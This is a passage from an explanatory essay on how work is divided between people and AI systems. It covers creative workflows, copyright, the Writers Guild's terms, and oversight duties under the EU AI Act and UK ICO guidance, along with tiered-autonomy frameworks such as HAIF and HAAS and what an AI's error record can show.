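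A designer usually has time to think before using the AI, unlike an operator in a control room, who may have only minutes to choose from a list. Thinking first is most worthwhile when the work has to be distinctive, when the designer is skilled, or when she knows something about the client that isn't in the brief. If several people are working on the same brief, each should write down a few ideas alone before anyone uses the AI. Otherwise they may all start from the same suggestion. Ten minutes and some rough sketches are enough, and the AI can then add to the list or help to compare the ideas.

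The AI can go first when someone is stuck, has little experience, or needs yet another version of a web banner. People who want inspiration can also look at other people's work. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), participants who first saw highly original human ideas about a different object were more original themselves, whether their partner was a person or GPT-4.

### Dialogue, toothpaste and a collapsing building

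The games company Ubisoft built an AI tool called Ghostwriter, which mostly generates options for the short lines that minor characters speak in large open-world games. A scriptwriter defines the character and the situation, the AI drafts several versions of a line, and the scriptwriter picks one and edits it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East presents this as a good order of work because the AI does the repetitive part after people have made the main creative decisions.

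Colgate-Palmolive, which makes toothpaste and other household goods, uses AI over a longer stretch of development, with people guiding the work from each step to the next.

| Step | AI's role | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Ubisoft: defining character and situation | None | The whole step |
| Ubisoft: drafting lines | Option generator | Choosing and editing |
| Colgate-Palmolive: finding unmet needs in consumer data | Accelerator | Guiding what goes forward |
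| Colgate-Palmolive: proposing products | Option generator | Guiding what goes forward |
| Colgate-Palmolive: testing reactions on simulated consumers | Closest to a verifier | Guiding what goes forward |

The last step is the most doubtful, because simulated consumers may like the same familiar ideas that the AI tends to propose. The company can detect this with real customers only if it also shows them some concepts that the simulation rejected.

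In film, AI can also produce what the audience sees. Netflix said in July 2025 that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires in its series *El Eternauta*, and that the sequence took a tenth of the time needed with conventional effects. The makers had already decided what to show, and AI helped them produce it faster. None of the three companies' accounts shows whether audiences or customers preferred the result.

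### Copyright

The division of work also affects whether the result can be copyrighted under US law. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. That can happen when a person's own work remains visible in the output, or when they creatively arrange or modify the output.

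Prompts alone aren't enough for copyright protection. In one example from Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the U.S. Copyright Office asked an AI for a picture of a cat in a robe. The AI determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a stray human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author. According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, a person's own work keeps its protection when AI merely assists with it.

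A publisher who uses an unchanged AI picture on the book cover may therefore be unable to stop a rival from copying it. If a designer paints a new figure into the picture, copyright can cover that figure. It can also cover a creative arrangement of the picture and lettering. An illustrator who has the AI tidy up her own drawing has the strongest copyright claim.

In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had attributed solely to his AI. Because Thaler named no human author, the court didn't have to decide how much human work copyright requires.

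### The Writers Guild's terms

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for US film and television writers, restricts how work is divided between writers and AI. Its current agreement with the studios runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, according to the WGA, and keeps the AI protections it won in 2023.

Under those terms, studios can't use AI to write or rewrite material, as LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reports. They also have to tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and they can't force writers to use AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*. A studio therefore can't have an AI draft a script and hire someone just to approve it.

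The main addition in 2026 concerns AI training. According to the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, studios must notify the union in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The union can then ask for talks, but it can't veto the license.

### Is choosing among AI options creative work?

Photographers may take hundreds of pictures and publish one, and most people would agree that choosing it takes creative skill. Kumar and colleagues treat selecting and refining ideas as one of the two core parts of creativity, along with generating them. AI may not make people better at choosing ideas. In the study by Liu and colleagues, students who used ChatGPT were generally no better than the others at recognising their own most creative idea.

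The Copyright Office has accepted that selecting AI material can count as authorship. In early 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture that Kent Keirsey, the head of an AI image company, made by repeatedly replacing parts of an AI image. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the AI material, but not the individual pieces.

But a photographer also decides where to stand and when to press the button, while someone who picks one of eight AI covers may have decided very little about any of them. The students who could only accept or reject the AI's stories felt detached from them, and one was "far from proud of" the result. Most of Doshi and Hauser's raters still considered writing with AI a "creative act", but they reduced a writer's ownership claim by at least 25% if she had received AI ideas.

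Choosing can therefore take skill without making someone the author or giving her much satisfaction. She is more of an author, and gets more satisfaction, when more of the decisions in the finished work are hers. The art director shapes a cover far more if she rejects thirty options, combines two and has the figure redrawn than if she takes the first one she likes.

How to divide creative work also depends on what the person's job was before. An art director has always chosen among other people's pictures, so an AI that generates options leaves her role much as it was, but an illustrator would be choosing pictures instead of drawing them. Brookings advises employers to keep individual contributions visible and give workers real responsibility for the result. For the illustrator, that could mean drawing the cover herself and using the AI to get feedback on her ideas.

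## Who decides the division, who answers for it, and when should it change?

An employer usually decides whether an illustrator draws the covers or chooses from covers made by an AI, but the illustrator may get the blame if the one she chose turns out to copy someone else's picture. Bara, whose HAIF framework sorts work into tiers of autonomy, wants every AI output to have a named human owner. He argues that if responsibility belongs to a "process", nobody has enough reason to keep checking carefully. The owner doesn't have to read everything, and may only need to confirm that the monitoring worked when a step runs mostly unattended.

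Naming the person responsible for a decision doesn't help if they can't overrule the AI. Suppose a hiring manager has six hours for 300 applications that an AI has scored, and reading one properly takes five minutes. She can read 72 and has no time for the other 228. If she sees the scores but not the applicants' answers, she also lacks the information to disagree. And if she has to justify every departure from the scores to a director, her authority is only formal. In each case she will probably reject the same people the AI would have rejected without her.

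It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they could have changed. A doctor can answer for how she read an AI-drafted note in the time she had. The clinic's manager answers for how much time the doctor had and for whether anyone measured how many errors she catches. The supplier answers for known faults and for warning the clinic before changing the model. If a step is fully automated, whoever chose to automate it and can stop it is mainly responsible.

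As Bara points out, a reviewer must be able to verify the AI's work but doesn't have to be better at it than the AI. When nobody can verify it, he recommends better verification tools over "performative human review".

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and bring the system to a stop in a safe state. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

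Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to support them. The hiring manager with six hours arguably lacks that support, though neither article specifies how long to spend on each application.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to review each result, so the AI can run a step alone if someone monitors it and can intervene. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement would be disproportionate under the law. If each checker misses 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 16% get past both. If the same close likenesses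 fool both checkers, as many as 40% could get through.

The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may achieve little, since doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were still misled by the AI's errors. A company could meet every requirement on paper and still have reviewers who miss most mistakes, and it would only know by measuring how many they catch.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The privacy think tank FPF (2026) notes that an amendment in July 2026 delayed the second date by a year, and that the Commission has yet to specify which requirements it may limit for some products. Cooley explains that most of the high-risk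 rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery because separate machinery rules cover it.

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, sorts AI by how much authority people keep. At Level 1, assistance, the AI adds to what a pilot or controller can perceive or helps them choose what to do. At Level 2, teaming, it acts under a person's direction (2A) or shares decisions with them (2B). At Level 3, advanced automation, it decides and acts with a person as a safeguard (3A) or without supervision (3B). An AI that offers options belongs to Level 1, and a fully automated step belongs to Level 3. An AI that checks a plan would also count as Level 1, so these levels, like the older scales, don't distinguish it from one that suggests the plan.

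### The UK's test of human involvement

In the UK, an organisation's legal duties depend on whether a person was meaningfully involved in a significant decision, such as refusing someone credit or a benefit. If nobody was, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and ask for human review. Tighter limits also apply to using sensitive data, such as health records.

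The data protection regulator, the ICO, sets out a test for human involvement in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) (ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*). For every decision, the reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and assess the decision while she can still affect it. She should also be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. The organisation should keep a record of what she did. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement.

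Spot checks don't count either. If people check only 20% of results, as HAIF initially suggests for its third tier, at least the other 80% are automated decisions under this test, however well the sampling detects faults.

The ICO also looked at how employers use recruitment software. Most believed the software only supported their hiring decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes from the evidence that they were using it to make those decisions. In one case study, the software rates applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every applicant, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button herself.

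Without planning to, the manager was in effect sending green applicants to a person and leaving red ones to the AI alone. That might be defensible if someone had tested how often the software rates a good applicant red. The employer can either have someone properly review each applicant or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

One safeguard is human review after the decision, which ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes from human involvement before it. Only people who ask for this review get it, and an applicant who doesn't know why she was rejected may not ask.

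ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* describes the guidance as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code. In November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts automated decisions in a similar way, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links it to an €825 million fine for Uber.

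### Who should choose?

These laws leave most of the choice to employers, who gain if a step becomes cheaper but may not notice the other purposes it served. The people who do the step know which facts the files leave out, but they may want to keep a pleasant task that an AI does better or hand over a dull one that it does badly. Many of the errors affect patients and job applicants, who usually have no say in how the work is divided.

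In the 2019 survey by Lubars and Tan, people who rated the same task often disagreed about how much of it to delegate to AI, so average preferences don't settle how a task should be divided. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.06 for tasks people imagined doing themselves and 0.17 for tasks they would ask someone else to do. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most divisive. The survey is a weak guide to what employees want today, because the respondents were members of the public recruited online and each rated a single task that was often not part of their job.

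The disagreement is still a reason to let individuals choose when nobody else's work depends on their choice. Two scriptwriters can each divide the drafting between themselves and AI differently if both deliver good scripts. A clinic needs a common rule for prescriptions, but it can ask its doctors and pharmacists what the rule would miss before adopting it.

### Should AI take over most steps?

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence, which the company aims to build, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. People who share this aim see dividing work between people and AI as temporary. They argue that if an AI does a step better, faster and at lower cost, keeping a person there makes the result worse and more expensive and slows the whole workflow. They also argue that automating the work would make goods cheaper and free people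 to spend their time as they like.

Some evidence supports them. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged factual statements, the best possible use of human checkers would have raised its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, call this the dominant programme in Silicon Valley but deny that AI inherently tends towards it. They accept that automation is sometimes good, and that some people oppose it out of narrow self-interest. They object that too much research goes into replacing people and too little into helping people and AI work together.

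Unger and Narayanan propose "white box" agents that reveal their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. They ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that AI had learned to produce finished programs with no readable code. Programmers could then only accept or reject a program, whereas they can inspect and change what real coding agents produce. Unger and Narayanan want professionals in law, medicine and other fields to be able to do the same, which would require records of how professionals work, not just what they produce. They acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records to automate those jobs.

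They also want faster agents, because you can at best delegate to a colleague who leaves the room for 20 minutes after every question, and you can't have a conversation with him.

Readable work makes checking easier, which favours the accelerator, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will check. At the software company that set out to double its output, the code was readable, yet the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

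Part of this dispute is factual. Experiments can test whether a person and an AI together do a given step better than the AI alone, and researchers can repeat them with each new model. Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation, which surveys could confirm or refute. It is harder to find out whether collaborative tools would be competitive if they received as much investment as automation, because nobody has made that investment.

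Other disagreements would remain even if both sides accepted the same data. They may disagree about whether a 1% better result is worth losing a satisfying job, or whether people should keep control of some decisions even when an AI would decide slightly better.

### HAIF's rules for changing tiers

HAIF's tiers run from light assistance to work that people only audit, and a step can move up or down. An AI starts each type of task with no record, whatever it has done elsewhere. It must spend at least three cycles in the first tier before moving up, then five in the second and eight in the third. With two-week cycles, as in Bara's imagined software team, reaching the top takes at least 32 weeks. For each move up, the AI must also have made no critical errors in the period and kept its error rate below the tier's threshold. The team must be able to do the checks that the new tier requires.

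Moving a step down a tier is much faster than moving it up. A step drops immediately after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the error threshold, or when the team no longer has enough capacity to check the work. Any team member can trigger the move without formal approval. Bara made moving down easier than moving up to counteract the pressure to delegate too much too soon.

The number of cycles is a poor measure of the AI's track record, though. In Bara's imagined team, the AI writes five software tests per cycle. If people check 20% of them, they will have checked only eight tests after eight cycles. Even if all eight are correct, the AI's error rate could be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. It would be better to require a set number of checked cases, with the number based on how much an error matters.

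The team should also set its threshold in advance and limit the number of attempts. Suppose a clinic plans to stop reviewing an AI's letters after any month in which it checks 40 and finds no errors. An AI that gets 5% of letters wrong has a 13% chance of passing in any one month, but an 81% chance of passing at least once in a year. The clinic can avoid this by counting all the letters it has checked since the system last changed.

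When the supplier updates the model, the clinic can run the new version on a few hundred old cases with known answers before switching. It should look at which answers changed as well as the total score. If the old version got 970 of 1,000 right and the new one gets 985, the new one may still fail on ten that the old one handled well. Reviewers who have learned where the old version goes wrong won't be looking for errors in those ten. The clinic should also retest when the patients or the instructions change, and measure its catch rate again when the reviewers change.

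### HAAS: fixed rules before learning

Software can also choose the role for each step and adjust it as results come in. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) presents a system with five modes: human-only, copilot (a person leads), peer (an equal split), supervised (the AI leads and a person approves) and autonomous. The supervised mode matches the accelerator role and the autonomous mode matches the fully automated step, but there is no separate mode for the verifier.

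Fixed rules first limit which modes are allowed. They might reserve regulatory reviews for people, for example, or forbid the autonomous mode for risky steps. A learning program then chooses among the remaining modes, trying them out and favouring those that have scored well on quality, time, cost and the worker's well-being. The rules come first because the program learns partly by trying options that may turn out badly, and without them it might try leaving the doctor out of prescriptions.

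Pelechano and colleagues tested five levels of strictness in simulations of software and manufacturing work, each with one person and one AI. The table gives averages over 30 runs of eight cycles each.

| Strictness of the rules | Software: steps run autonomously | Software: cost per feature | Manufacturing: steps run autonomously | Manufacturing: cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 56% | €161 | 40% | €147 |
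| Light | 55% | €162 | 39% | €145 |
| Moderate | 23% | €185 | 15% | €151 |
| Strong | 0% | €199 | 3% | €139 |
| Very strong | 0% | €244 | 3% | €145 |

In software, stricter rules raised costs. In manufacturing, strong rules gave the lowest cost and also reduced the worker's fatigue, which Pelechano and colleagues attribute to supervised work taking load off the person. The figures suggest this was possible because the strong rules replaced many steps that people had led or shared equally, as well as autonomous ones, so people's overall share of the manufacturing work barely changed, at about 34%. In software, people's share rose from 23% to 34%. The strong rules also fixed the mode for 70% of manufacturing steps, so little of the saving can be attributed to the learning program.

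Across eight scenarios, having no rules was best in four and having strong rules was best in the other four. When the standard simulations ran for 16 cycles instead of eight, moderate rules cost slightly less than no rules in both fields. But in all eight scenarios, giving every step to the AI cost less than any arrangement that involved people.

That last result follows largely from the assumptions. In the software simulation, the AI costs €2 an hour and a person €50, and formulas determine the quality of the work. Pelechano and colleagues chose plausible values for fatigue, trust and loss of skill, but didn't measure them in real workers. Removing the effect of skill loss changed nothing over eight cycles, so a company can't use the simulation to predict whether its staff will still be able to take over in five years. The simulated quality also varies only modestly around an average, so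 it poorly represents an AI that is nearly always right but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake. The researchers intend HAAS for comparing policies before a company adopts one, not for running the company.

### Does a good record justify more autonomy?

A good record is strong evidence about common errors but weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a clinic uses an AI to renew prescriptions and considers it equally likely that the AI makes a fatal error once in 20,000 cases or once in 2,000. The AI handles 200 renewals a month, and the clinic sees no fatal error in eight months. The chance of that record is 92% at the lower error rate and 45% at the higher one, so the clinic's confidence in the lower rate should rise only from 50% to about 67%.

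Fifty such clinics with the same system would handle 80,000 renewals in that time. They could expect about four fatal errors from the safer AI and 40 from the other, a difference they would easily see if they shared their records. But patients would have died by then, so it is better to share near misses too.

The record also has to show how the AI performs before reviewers correct its work. If a doctor has quietly corrected one renewal in 50, the clinic may have had no incidents, but errors like those would reach patients once she stops reviewing.

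Someone who favors relying on track records could reply that we let doctors and pilots work alone without proof that they will never make a rare mistake. The fair comparison is with whoever does the step now. If doctors make a certain serious error once in 500 renewals, about 1,500 well-checked cases without one would be good evidence that the AI is no worse, by the 3/*n* rule. A track record can therefore justify more autonomy fairly quickly where current practice is poor, but no single clinic will collect enough cases where practice is already very safe. A fault in a widely used model can also harm patients in fifty clinics in the same week, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients.

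Bara describes a paradox in which oversight becomes more necessary but harder to justify as AI gets more capable. He expects planted errors and periods of unaided work to be among the first practices busy teams drop. An understaffed manager has the same motive to cut the review of renewals after a clean year, so someone who isn't responsible for the budget should have to approve the cut.

The clinic can also limit any added autonomy to tasks where a rare failure would do limited harm. For example, it could let the AI renew skin cream prescriptions unattended but still have a doctor approve every blood thinner prescription, no matter how good the AI's record on creams becomes.
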